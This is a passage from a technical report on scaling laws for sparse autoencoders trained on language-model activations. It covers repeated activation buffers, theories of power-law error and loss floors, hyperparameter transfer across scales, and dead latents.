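Koriagin and colleagues distinguish the number of unique activations, U, from the total number shown to the SAE, T. Repeating activations gives the optimiser more chances to fit features already in the stored set, called the buffer, but cannot add features that the buffer lacks. If activations were independent, a feature that occurs on a fraction p of tokens would be missing from the buffer with probability (1 − p)^U. For a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, this probability is 37% with a million unique activations and 0.005% with ten million. The researchers use the formula only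 as motivation, because neighbouring tokens in a document are correlated.

The main experiment has 96 runs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, all with an average of 32 active latents. It combines four dictionary sizes (16,000 to 128,000 latents), three training lengths (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens) and eight buffer sizes, from 1/128 of the training length to the full length. Runs with the same dictionary size and training length use the same amount of SAE training compute, so any difference in loss between them comes from the variety of the data.

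Very small buffers gave a higher loss. With 32,000 latents and 128 million training tokens, the normalised MSE was 0.413 with one million unique activations and 0.339 when every activation was new. But the loss soon stopped improving as the buffer grew. Koriagin and colleagues counted a buffer as large enough if its explained variance was within 0.005 of the best in its group of eight runs. By this rule, the buffer could be at least 8 times smaller than the full set of activations for every combination of dictionary size and training length, and 64 times smaller in the best case. For the dictionary with 16,000 latents, the 64-fold reduction cut storage from 9.54 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes.

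To put repeated data into a scaling law, they convert it into an equivalent number of new activations. Let R = T/U − 1 be the number of repeat passes after the first. They assume that the value of a repeat pass decays exponentially, as e^(−r/R*), where R* is a fitted constant. Adding up the passes gives the effective count

N_eff = U[1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

When R is much smaller than R*, N_eff is close to T and repeated activations are almost as good as new ones. When R is much larger, N_eff levels off at U(1 + R*), and further passes add almost nothing. This form comes from earlier work on language models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text.

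The fitted surface is the familiar one with N_eff in place of T:

L = E + A/n^α + B/N_eff^β

The constants are the same as in the Llama examples. The new part is R* = 103.3/n^0.526, where n is the number of latents in thousands, so larger dictionaries benefit from fewer passes. Using a single R* of 13.7 for all sizes gave a clearly worse fit by the Akaike criterion. The table shows the smallest sufficient buffers at 1.28 billion training tokens, with the last two columns calculated from the fit.

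| Latents | Sufficient buffer | Passes | R* | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 24 | 466 million |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 17 | 603 million |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 12 | 753 million |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 8 | 908 million |

The sufficient buffer grows in proportion to the dictionary, at about 1,250 unique activations per latent. This ratio is approximate because the tested buffers double in size at each step. In six of the twelve combinations of dictionary size and training length, the surface predicts a buffer twice as large as the one that was sufficient in the runs.

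With 32,000 latents and 640 million training tokens, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs needed 40 million unique activations, the same as BatchTopK. SAEs trained on Python code also needed 40 million, while those trained on mathematical text needed 80 million.

The rule allows a team to give up 0.005 of explained variance by repeating data, which is more than the 0.0035 that the 64,000-latent dictionary gained when its training length doubled from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens. Under a stricter tolerance of 0.0025, the buffer for the largest dictionary at 640 million tokens could shrink only fourfold. A team that plans to repeat activations should therefore use N_eff, not T, to forecast the loss.

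Repeating activations also changes the compute count. In the earlier Llama example, producing an activation took as much compute as training on it with a dictionary of 142,000 latents. If the buffer holds 1,250 activations per latent, the compute for producing it is proportional to n, and the total becomes

C = 12nd(T + 178 million)

Producing the activations then adds the equivalent of about 178 million training tokens to a run of any dictionary size. For long runs, this largely removes the bend that activation compute causes in the isoFLOP contours. The calculation assumes that the ratio of 1,250 holds at other sizes and that the team can store the buffer. Koriagin and colleagues give a similar formula for the compute saved but did not measure running times.

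### Larger dictionaries gain more from data

The surface adds a width term and a data term, which implies that more training helps every dictionary by the same amount. The published results do not match this well. The table shows how much the best explained variance improved with longer training.

| Latents | 128 million to 640 million tokens | 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.0129 | 0.0008 |
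| 32,000 | 0.0193 | 0.0007 |
| 64,000 | 0.0347 | 0.0035 |
| 128,000 | 0.0380 | 0.0087 |
| Surface, any size | 0.0233 | 0.0057 |

The two smaller dictionaries had almost converged by 640 million tokens, while the largest was still improving. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also found that larger dictionaries needed more tokens. The number that brought the data term below a fixed tolerance grew as about n^0.6, whereas in an additive surface it would be the same for every dictionary.

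The choice of learning rate may contribute to the pattern. Koriagin and colleagues used the same peak rate for every dictionary size, but the best rate may fall as dictionaries grow.

The mismatch matters for isoFLOP curves because the right-hand side of each contour consists of large dictionaries trained on few tokens. At 128,000 latents and 128 million tokens, the surface predicts a normalised MSE of 0.315, but the best measured value was 0.327. The real contour therefore rises more steeply on that side than predicted, and its minimum is probably at a smaller dictionary size, so the best sizes calculated from this surface in earlier sections are likely to be somewhat too large.

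### Predicting runs left out of the fit

Koriagin and colleagues first tested the surface by fitting it to the shortest and longest training lengths and predicting the one in between. The root-mean-square error was 0.0031 in explained variance, smaller than the 0.0048 for the fit to all 96 runs. This interpolation is an easy test, because a surface with errors of opposite sign at the two ends can still be accurate in the middle. For the smallest dictionary, the surface predicts too high a loss at 128 million tokens and too low a loss at 1.28 billion, and for the largest dictionary the errors are reversed.

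The second test is closer to what a team needs. They fitted the surface to the three smaller dictionaries and predicted the losses of the 128,000-latent dictionary. The predictions were good at 1.28 billion tokens but less accurate for shorter runs, in which the large dictionary was undertrained.

A hand calculation from the published losses gives a similar result. As with evenly spaced budgets, the improvement in loss should shrink by a constant factor with each doubling of the dictionary. The losses at 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 latents determine that factor, which can then be used to predict the loss at 128,000.

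| Training tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | Predicted at 128,000 | Measured at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.3607 | 0.3390 | 0.3352 | 0.3345 | 0.3270 |
| 640 million | 0.3478 | 0.3197 | 0.3005 | 0.2874 | 0.2890 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.3470 | 0.3190 | 0.2970 | 0.2797 | 0.2803 |

At 1.28 billion tokens, the prediction is off by only 0.0006, even though the same three losses imply a floor of 0.216, compared with 0.240 in the full surface. But both this calculation and the published test extend the dictionary only twofold. A team planning a dictionary with millions of latents would have to extrapolate many times further.

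The surface also fitted results from two other Llama layers and three Qwen models, with errors of at most 0.0009. For these fits, Koriagin and colleagues kept the shape of the curve and refitted its level to the new measurements. The results show that the same shape applies to these layers and models, but the loss still had to be measured to set the level. All the autoencoders in these fits had 32,000 latents, so the width exponent remains untested outside layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B.

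Each combination in the main grid was run only once, with a single random seed. At 128 million tokens, going from 32,000 to 64,000 latents lowered the loss by 0.0038, but the next doubling lowered it by 0.0082. Under a power law, the second improvement should have been smaller. Chance, undertraining or a poorly suited learning rate could each explain the difference, and a few repeated runs would help tell them apart. Without repeats, it is also unclear how much of the 0.0031 error in the first test is noise and how much comes from the surface having the wrong shape.

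## Why the error follows a power law and why it levels off

The formulas in the previous sections fit the measured losses but do not explain why extra latents bring diminishing gains, or why the loss seems to approach a floor. Understanding the causes would help a team judge when the curve should continue and when it should bend. The most developed account of the power law treats training as a problem of dividing latents among features. The floor has several competing explanations.

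### Dividing latents among features

Michaud and colleagues adapted their model from Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, where a neural network divides its capacity among clusters of data. They assume that an activation vector is a sum of features, and that feature i is present on a small fraction p_i of tokens. Each latent responds to only one feature, and different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The errors on different features then add up without interacting, so the expected loss is

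loss = Σ p_i L_i(m_i), with Σ m_i = n

Here m_i is the number of latents assigned to feature i, and L_i(m_i) is the loss on that feature alone. The best SAE divides its n latents among the features so that this sum is as small as possible.

The assumptions are only roughly true. SAEs have many more latents than the activations have dimensions, so the features cannot all be perpendicular. Latents also interfere with each other. In feature absorption, for example, a latent for a general feature does not activate on tokens where a more specific latent already represents that feature.

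In the simplest case, every feature is either absent or present at full strength. One latent can reconstruct such a feature completely, and a second adds nothing, so the best SAE covers the n most common features. Suppose the frequency of a feature falls with its rank as i^−(1+φ). The features left out then have a total frequency of about

Σ_{i>n} i^−(1+φ) ≈ n^−φ/φ

The loss is therefore a power law in dictionary size, with φ as the width exponent. If φ is 0.5, the 10,000th most common feature is a thousandth as common as the 100th, and quadrupling the dictionary halves the loss. Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency, as this model predicts.

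Brill also suggests why frequencies might follow a power law. He randomly links neighbouring points on a grid of possible inputs, where a link means that the same function handles both points. At a critical density of links, the sizes of the connected clusters follow a power law, which gives φ = 1 for high-dimensional data. The SAE width exponents in earlier sections are all below 0.5, so this argument makes power-law frequencies plausible but doesn't predict the right exponent. Brill tested the theory on toy data simulated from such grids, not on language.

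### Features that can use many latents

Some features have more than one dimension. For instance, language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A feature whose values trace out a curve or surface is called a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Four latents are enough to reconstruct any point on it, but larger SAEs reached a slightly lower loss because each latent covered a shorter arc. This is called tiling, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents tiled the circle.

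Suppose the loss on each feature falls gradually, as m^−τ. (Michaud and colleagues call the two exponents α and β; this report uses φ and τ to avoid confusion with the width and data exponents.) A power law is a natural guess. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) argues that when a network fits a function on a manifold, its loss exponent is about 4 divided by the manifold's intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which a point on it can move), so the exponent shrinks as the dimension grows.

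At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot lower the loss. The gain from one more latent, τp_i m_i^−(1+τ), must therefore be the same for every feature that has any latents. Solving for m_i gives

m_i ∝ i^−r, where r = (1+φ)/(1+τ)

Let F be the number of features that get at least one latent. The last of them gets exactly one, so m_i = (F/i)^r, and adding up all the latents gives

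n = F^r · Σ_{i≤F} i^−r

When τ is larger than φ, r is below 1 and the sum grows as F^(1−r)/(1−r). The powers of F combine to give n ≈ F/(1−r), so the number of features covered grows in proportion to the dictionary size. The loss falls as n^−φ, as it does when each feature needs only one latent.

When τ is smaller than φ, r is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. The number of features covered then grows only as n^((1+τ)/(1+φ)), because the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary is. The error on these common features falls as n^−τ. The error from uncovered features falls faster, so the total error also falls as n^−τ at large sizes. In both cases the width exponent is the smaller of φ and τ.

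What the SAE learns can differ enormously. The table gives the results of these formulas for a dictionary of 100 million latents with φ = 0.5.

| | τ = 1 | τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Features covered | 25 million | 190,000 |
| Share of latents on the most common feature | 0.4% | 34% |
| Increase in features covered with ten times the latents | 10-fold | 5-fold |
| Width exponent | 0.5 | 0.05 |

A single manifold is enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent. With 100 million latents and τ well below φ, the SAE covered only 3 million features and put the other 97 million latents on the manifold. Setting τ to 0.05 and equalising the gains reproduces this split.

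The model is less useful for the data term of the loss surface. Brill derives a data exponent of φ/(1+φ) for the case where rare features are missing from the training data. Using the Llama SAEs' width exponent of 0.486 as φ gives 0.33, but Koriagin and colleagues fitted 0.477. Brill's formula assumes a model with unlimited capacity, whereas an SAE of fixed size has no latents for the rarest features, so their absence from the data does not increase its loss. Its data term probably depends more on how fast the optimiser learns common features.

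### Which regime real SAEs are in

Michaud and colleagues measured τ by training SAEs on one artificial manifold at a time. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents and was still falling at 10,000. This decline is slow enough to cause problems for almost any plausible φ.

When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had apparently learned a set of axes for the space, with one latent for each of the two directions along each axis. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs both behaved this way. Distance from the centre corresponds to how strongly a feature is present, which varies in real activations, so Michaud and colleagues consider this result the best argument that manifolds do little harm in practice.

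Estimating φ is harder, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they were active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell with slopes of −0.74 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with 32,000. They take this to suggest a φ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model, frequency falls as i^−(1+φ), so these slopes would make φ negative, at −0.26 and −0.43. With a negative φ, the total frequency of the uncovered features would be infinite and the model would give no power law. The slope may steepen among rarer latents. A feature's contribution to the error depends on its strength as well as its frequency.

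Their other estimate uses the exponents that relate language-model loss to parameter count, 0.07 and 0.34. This assumes, speculatively, that SAE features are the same units that language models learn as they grow. At 0.07, φ would be barely above the τ measured on spheres.

Tiling should also be visible in the decoder, because latents that tile a small manifold must have decoder vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. When they examined these latents in one SAE, every such neighbour was dead, so the pairs were not dividing up a manifold. SAEs trained on the image model Inception-v1 had many more near-copies, but these could be plain duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

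Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, but later work on language models suggests that the answer lies between their two toy cases. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues distinguish tiling from capture, where a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold. They first trained SAEs with 512 latents on mixtures of known manifolds in 128 dimensions. Capture was best with about four latents active per point. With fewer, the SAEs split manifolds across unrelated groups of latents, and with many more, redundant latents were active together.

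Bhalla and colleagues found that concepts such as age, temperature and colour form smooth curves and surfaces in Llama-3.1 8B. They also found that SAEs represented these with a mixture of capture and tiling, which they call dilution. Real manifolds therefore seem to use more latents than a set of axes would need. But the regime depends on how quickly those extra latents reduce the loss, which we can't determine by counting them.

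If tiling with τ = 0.05 determined the reducible loss, the width exponent would be close to 0.05. The measured exponents are much larger, at 0.486 for the Llama SAEs and 0.38 to 0.40 in Zaher and colleagues' fits for Gemma 2 2B. This is some indirect evidence against tiling, but the fitted curves include a floor, and a component that falls as slowly as n^−0.05 would be hard to distinguish from that floor. It would shrink by only 10% over the eightfold range of sizes that Koriagin and colleagues trained.

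### Noise in the activations

In the allocation model, the reconstruction error has no floor, because enough latents would cover every feature. Gao and colleagues had to include a floor in their fits, even though an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct any vector perfectly with a single active latent.

Gao and colleagues tentatively explain the floor by suggesting that activations mix components with different amounts of structure. An SAE can learn a recurring feature once and use it on millions of tokens. Random noise has no recurring features, so each additional latent helps only with the few vectors that happen to point in its direction. To measure how slowly the loss falls on noise, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise with 32 active latents. The width exponent was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations, which have the same number of dimensions.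 At these exponents, halving the loss takes about 34 million times as many latents for the noise and about 14 times as many for the GPT-2 activations.

The experiment shows that if activations contain some noise, the total loss falls quickly at first as the SAE learns the structured part, then flattens as the noise makes up more of what remains. It does not show whether GPT-4's activations contain noise, or how much.

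### Splitting the error into parts

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a linear function of the activation x could predict the error vector x − x̂ in 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B. If an SAE has not learned some directions, the error contains the part of x that lies along them, and a linear function can recover much of it. Mistakes made by the nonlinear encoder are harder to recover this way.

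The linear function explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. The squared length of the error was more predictable, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Engels and colleagues call the part of the error vector that the linear function can't predict nonlinear error. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant when sparsity was held fixed. The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. At four other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though those layers had too few SAEs for a firm conclusion.

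To interpret the split, they write the error as a sum of three things:

error = missing features + dense activity + introduced error

Dense activity is anything that a few directions cannot capture, including the noise that Gao and colleagues proposed. Introduced error arises when the SAE's existing latents have slightly wrong directions or strengths. Only the error from missing features should shrink steadily as the dictionary grows. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part of the error consists mostly of missing features and dense activity, and the nonlinear part mostly of introduced error. At layer 20, the floor of a power law fitted to the total error was higher than the nonlinear error, so some linear error would also remain in a very large SAE.

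They checked this interpretation on artificial activations made from an SAE's own reconstructions, where they could add known amounts of noise. Their estimate of dense activity correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the input, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the output. The method failed on activations built from random directions, where the supposedly constant part changed as they removed features, even without added noise. The split therefore depends on how real features are arranged, which is not fully known.

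Other tests supported the same conclusion, but the effects were small. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one SAE. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained on the linear part and 59% on the nonlinear part, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains somewhat fewer learnable features. They also replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that searches for a better set of active latents for each token. This cut the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. A better encoder alone is therefore unlikely to remove the floor, at least with existing dictionaries.

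### Dimension and curvature across layers

If the shape of the activations determines the scaling law, layers whose activations have different shapes should have different laws. Zaher and colleagues tested this on 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they fitted a width exponent at 50 active latents and measured the geometry of 50,000 activation vectors. They estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbours. They estimated curvature by fitting one flat surface to a vector's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest, then measuring how much worse the second fit was.

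Exponents were lower in layers with higher curvature. Curvature alone explained most of the variation in the exponent across layers (R² = 0.979 in the 2B model and 0.929 in the 9B model). A relation fitted to one model also predicted the exponents of the other, with an R² of 0.92 from 2B to 9B and 0.97 from 9B to 2B.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because curvature and the exponent both change smoothly with depth, and any two smooth curves can match well. Zaher and colleagues therefore held out whole blocks of neighbouring layers, dropped the layers next to each block from the fit, and predicted the held-out exponents. For this test, they calculated the exponents directly from two widths. A negative R² means the prediction was worse than always guessing the average.

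| Predictor | 2B, fitted layers | 2B, held-out layers | 9B, fitted layers | 9B, held-out layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, cubic spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Depth fitted the known layers best but predicted new ones badly, while geometry still predicted them. The comparison somewhat favours geometry, because depth models have to extrapolate into the missing block, whereas geometry is measured inside it. Neither predictor could predict the residuals left after fitting the other.

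Most layers have only two widths, so these exponents were fitted without a floor, and a high floor lowers exponents fitted this way. Curvature may therefore predict the height of the floor more than the speed of improvement. At the six layers with enough widths to fit a floor, the floor was higher where curvature and intrinsic dimension were higher. Six layers in two related models are too few to separate the effects of curvature and intrinsic dimension.

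To separate the effects of intrinsic dimension (4 to 16) and curvature, Zaher and colleagues generated 150 artificial manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They varied the two independently and included 13 flat manifolds. On each manifold, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents at five widths from 256 to 4,096. The table gives the R² for predicting the rate of improvement with width and the error that remained at the largest width.

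| | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Intrinsic dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained. The SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly, with a normalised error below 0.00002.

The effect of curvature has a geometric explanation. Any set of k active latents spans a flat space of at most k dimensions. Near any point, a curved surface of dimension q bends away from its tangent space in up to q(q+1)/2 further directions, so a fixed set of latents needs up to q + q(q+1)/2 dimensions to follow the bend. 32 active latents can supply that many only up to q = 6, so the regressions in the table use the 113 curved manifolds with seven or more dimensions. The six Gemma layers have intrinsic dimensions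 of about 15 to 26 and would require between 135 and 377 dimensions, far more than 50 active latents can supply.

The width exponents and floors measured on Gemma also depend on how Google trained the SAEs. Google trained those with up to 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with 32,000 to 524,000 on 8 billion, and those with a million on 16 billion. By OpenAI's estimate of how training time grows with width, the largest needed about 60 billion. An undertrained wide SAE has too high a loss, which flattens the curve and can raise the fitted floor. Google used the same schedule at every layer, so training length cannot easily explain the differences between layers, and the artificial SAEs were all trained with the same stopping rule. But longer training could change the absolute values of the Gemma exponents and floors.

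### A true limit or a slower power law

None of these explanations requires the error to have a strict lower limit. Zaher and colleagues argue that curvature would leave some error even with unlimited latents, because each set of active latents spans a flat space. But an SAE can use different latents in different places, so as the dictionary grows, each set has to cover a smaller patch of the surface. Smaller patches are closer to flat, so the error from curvature can keep shrinking.

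If n latents tile a surface of dimension q, the width of each patch shrinks as n^(−1/q). The distance between the surface and a flat patch grows with the square of that width, so the squared error falls as n^(−4/q). Sharma and Kaplan derived the same exponent for neural networks. For dimensions of 15 to 26, 4/q ranges from 0.27 to 0.15. Treating a layer as one smooth surface is a crude simplification, but the calculation shows how curvature can produce a slow decline where a fitted curve has a floor.

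Noise behaves similarly. The number of ways to choose k latents from n grows about as n^k, and each choice covers a k-dimensional slice of the d-dimensional space. Counting the slices needed to come close to every vector gives a maximum exponent of about 2k/(d − k). The formula gives 0.087 for OpenAI's noise experiment, where the measured exponent was 0.04. With 32 active latents on Llama-3.1 8B, it gives only 0.016, so an eightfold larger dictionary would reduce the noise component by 3% at most. These two estimates are illustrations, not published results.

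Fits over the available widths can hardly distinguish such a component from a constant. For example, OpenAI's law for converged SAEs with 32 active latents has a floor of 0.199, but a sum of two power laws with exponents of 0.04 and 0.21 and no floor can match it at 2,048, 32,768 and 524,288 latents. Between those sizes, the two curves differ by less than 0.1%.

| Latents | Law with a floor | Two power laws |
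|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 32,768 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 524,288 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 16.8 million | 0.299 | 0.294 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.250 | 0.232 |
| 1.1 trillion | 0.215 | 0.167 |

The Akaike criterion favors a floor over a second power law at five of the six Gemma layers. This is weak evidence of a true limit, because the criterion penalizes extra constants and a floor uses one fewer.

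Choosing between a floor and a slow power law makes little difference to most forecasts. The predictions differ by only 0.005 when extrapolating from 524,288 latents to 16.8 million, a 32-fold increase in dictionary size, or about a thousandfold increase in compute if training tokens grow in proportion. If the floor is really a slow power law, the fit with a floor gives a forecast that is slightly too high. The difference becomes important when someone treats the floor as a limit on how good any SAE could be. In this example, the fit with two power laws drops below that floor at about 24 billion latents.

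A converged SAE with 16 million latents would be large enough to start to distinguish the two curves, provided that the error in its loss was well below 0.005. OpenAI's SAE of that size can't distinguish them because it had not converged, and the unfinished training could easily hide a difference this small.

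## What must stay the same between small and large runs

A scaling law describes SAEs trained in one particular way, so it can predict the loss of a large SAE only if the team trains that SAE as well for its size as the small ones. Some settings, such as the number of active latents, need the same value in every run. Others, such as the learning rate, have to change with scale because a value that suits a small SAE is wrong for a large one.

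### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step. If the rate is too low, the budget runs out before the SAE has learned much, and if it is too high, training becomes unstable. The right rate falls as SAEs grow. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate that converges scales as 1/√n, where n is the dictionary size, so a dictionary 100 times as large needs a rate ten times lower. Mudide and colleagues later used this rule to set the rates for their Switch SAEs.

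Using one learning rate for a whole sweep distorts the contours. The worked contour for Llama-3.1 8B ran from 32,000 to 512,000 latents, and by the 1/√n rule the rate should fall fourfold over that range. A rate tuned on small dictionaries would raise the losses of larger ones and move the contour's minimum towards smaller sizes. Because the best dictionaries get larger as the budget grows, the error grows too, and it changes the slope of the fitted line as well as its height.

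Templeton and colleagues used a fixed learning rate for their main sweep on Claude 3 Sonnet. They then tuned the rate for the best combinations of latents and training steps at different compute budgets. The best rate fell approximately as a power law in compute, so they extrapolated this trend to choose rates for the larger runs. Their method takes far less compute than tuning the rate at every point of the sweep. But the best combinations might have been different with tuned rates, as Anthropic had noted a month earlier. A final run with a tuned rate should also have a lower loss than a frontier fitted to fixed-rate runs predicts, so a loss below the prediction would not show that the frontier was right.

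In the Llama example, the best dictionary size grows as C^0.495. Combined with the 1/√n rule, this means the learning rate should fall as about C^−0.25, or to about a third of its value with a hundred times the compute. This is only a rough guide, because the rule gives the largest rate that converges, not the best rate for a fixed budget. The best rate for L(C) is about four times the one for L(n), so a team also can't reuse rates from converged runs on an isoFLOP contour.

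Theory for simpler models also predicts a lower learning rate for larger runs. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives a best learning rate that decreases as the compute budget grows. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that, in linear networks with several layers, the best rate approaches zero as the network gets wider under the standard way of scaling weights, but approaches a constant above zero under an alternative scaling called μP. A similar scheme for SAEs might let a team tune the rate once on a small dictionary, but the proof does not cover TopK or ReLU encoders.

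A team can test its rule by tuning the learning rate at the minimum of every contour except the largest, extrapolating to the largest, and trying rates above and below the predicted one.

### Batch size, clipping and other optimiser settings

The batch size is the number of tokens the optimiser uses for each update. SAE teams had typically used 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, but Gao and colleagues used 131,072 for most experiments because large batches make it easier to spread training over many processors.

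The number of updates probably explains why batch size changes L(C) but hardly changes the converged loss. The best Llama run at 2 × 10^17 FLOPs uses 89 million tokens, which is about 22,000 updates with batches of 4,096 but only 680 with batches of 131,072. A run on a contour stops when its compute runs out, even if more updates would lower the loss, whereas a converged run continues until the loss stops improving. Having too few updates is also a problem for weight averaging. With OpenAI's coefficient of 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, which is longer than the 680-update run.

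Beyond the critical batch size, a larger batch no longer makes each update proportionally more useful. Anthropic believed its batches were below this size in both its April 2024 recipe (2,048 or 4,096) and its January 2025 recipe (32,768). Its default learning rate rose fourfold between the two, although other parts of the recipe also changed. To check that a batch is small enough, a team can halve it at the smallest budget, retune the learning rate and see whether the loss improves.

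Small runs may not need gradient clipping, so it is easy to leave out of the sweep. OpenAI trained its GPT-2 small SAEs without clipping but needed it for its GPT-4 SAEs. Clipping changes L(C), so a team that expects to need it in the large run should also use it in the sweep.

The small constant ε in the Adam optimiser may need to change with scale. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients plus ε. If the gradients shrink to about the size of ε, the updates shrink too, and the SAE learns more slowly than expected for its learning rate. Gao and colleagues set ε to 6.25 × 10^−10 in many of their experiments and lowered it further for some of the largest runs.

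### How dead latents bend the curve

A dead latent uses compute and memory but adds nothing to the reconstruction, so an SAE with many dead latents behaves like a smaller one. If the same fraction died at every size, say 10%, the law's exponent would stay the same, because replacing n with 0.9n changes only the constant A. Forecasts go wrong when the fraction rises with n, as it did in Anthropic's three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet.

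| SAE | Latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 16.8 million | 7% | 15.6 million |

OpenAI's SAE had half as many latents as Anthropic's largest but a third more live ones. In Anthropic's series, increasing the total number of latents, n, by a factor of 32 increased the number of live ones by a factor of only 11, so the number of live latents grew as about n^0.7.

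Suppose the width term depends on the number of live latents. Below a million latents, almost none are dead and the term falls as n^−α, but above a million it falls as n^−0.7α. With the Llama exponent of 0.486, the exponent above a million would be only 0.34. At 34 million latents, the width term would then be 67% higher than a law fitted to the small SAEs would predict. If the sweep extended past a million latents, the team might mistake the slower decline for a loss floor.

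A low share of dead latents in small runs may not carry over to large ones. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and that it had trained dictionaries of up to several million latents without issues. A month later, its SAE with 4 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet had 35% dead. The TopK SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) have 16,384 latents, and none had more than three dead at any recorded checkpoint. That result is little evidence about SAEs a thousand times larger.

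The dead fraction also depends heavily on sparsity. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trained TopK SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B for 800 million tokens each. The table shows the share of dead latents on the residual stream at layer 15.

| Active latents | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27% | 46% | 61% |
| 64 | 2% | 8% | 19% |
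| 128 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

With 32 active latents (k = 32), quadrupling the dictionary only doubled the number of live latents, from 12,000 to 25,000. With k = 128, nearly all latents stayed live, so a sweep at that setting would not reveal the dead latents at k = 32. A sweep at another layer would not reveal them either. At layer 23 with k = 32, only 1.4% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead.

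*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which dictionary size had no measurable effect on the validation loss of its sparsest SAEs. One possible reason is that dead latents never revived during training.

Some of the rise in dead latents comes from how researchers count them. A latent counts as dead if it is inactive for 10 million tokens, but the average latent activates less often in a larger dictionary. With k = 32, it activates once every 512 tokens in a dictionary of 16,384, and about once every million tokens in a dictionary of 33.6 million. In the larger dictionary, a working latent that activates a tenth as often as average would have a 39% chance of being counted as dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial activations, found that latents it had counted as dead at low sparsity levels did occasionally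 activate, but too rarely to be detected in its window of a million samples. This effect probably explains less of Anthropic's 65%, since those SAEs had up to 300 active latents per token.

### Keeping latents alive

Without any countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. Two measures together accounted for most of the improvement. Tied initialisation starts each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, so that a latent at first responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. The auxiliary loss, called AuxK, gives dead latents a gradient to learn from. It takes the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, selects the dead latents that come closest to activating, typically 512, and trains them to reconstruct e. With ê as their reconstruction, the full loss is

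‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

Tied initialisation can't explain why OpenAI had 7% dead latents and Anthropic had 65%, because both used it. OpenAI also used an auxiliary loss (AuxK) and Anthropic did not, but their activation functions and subject models differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AuxK.

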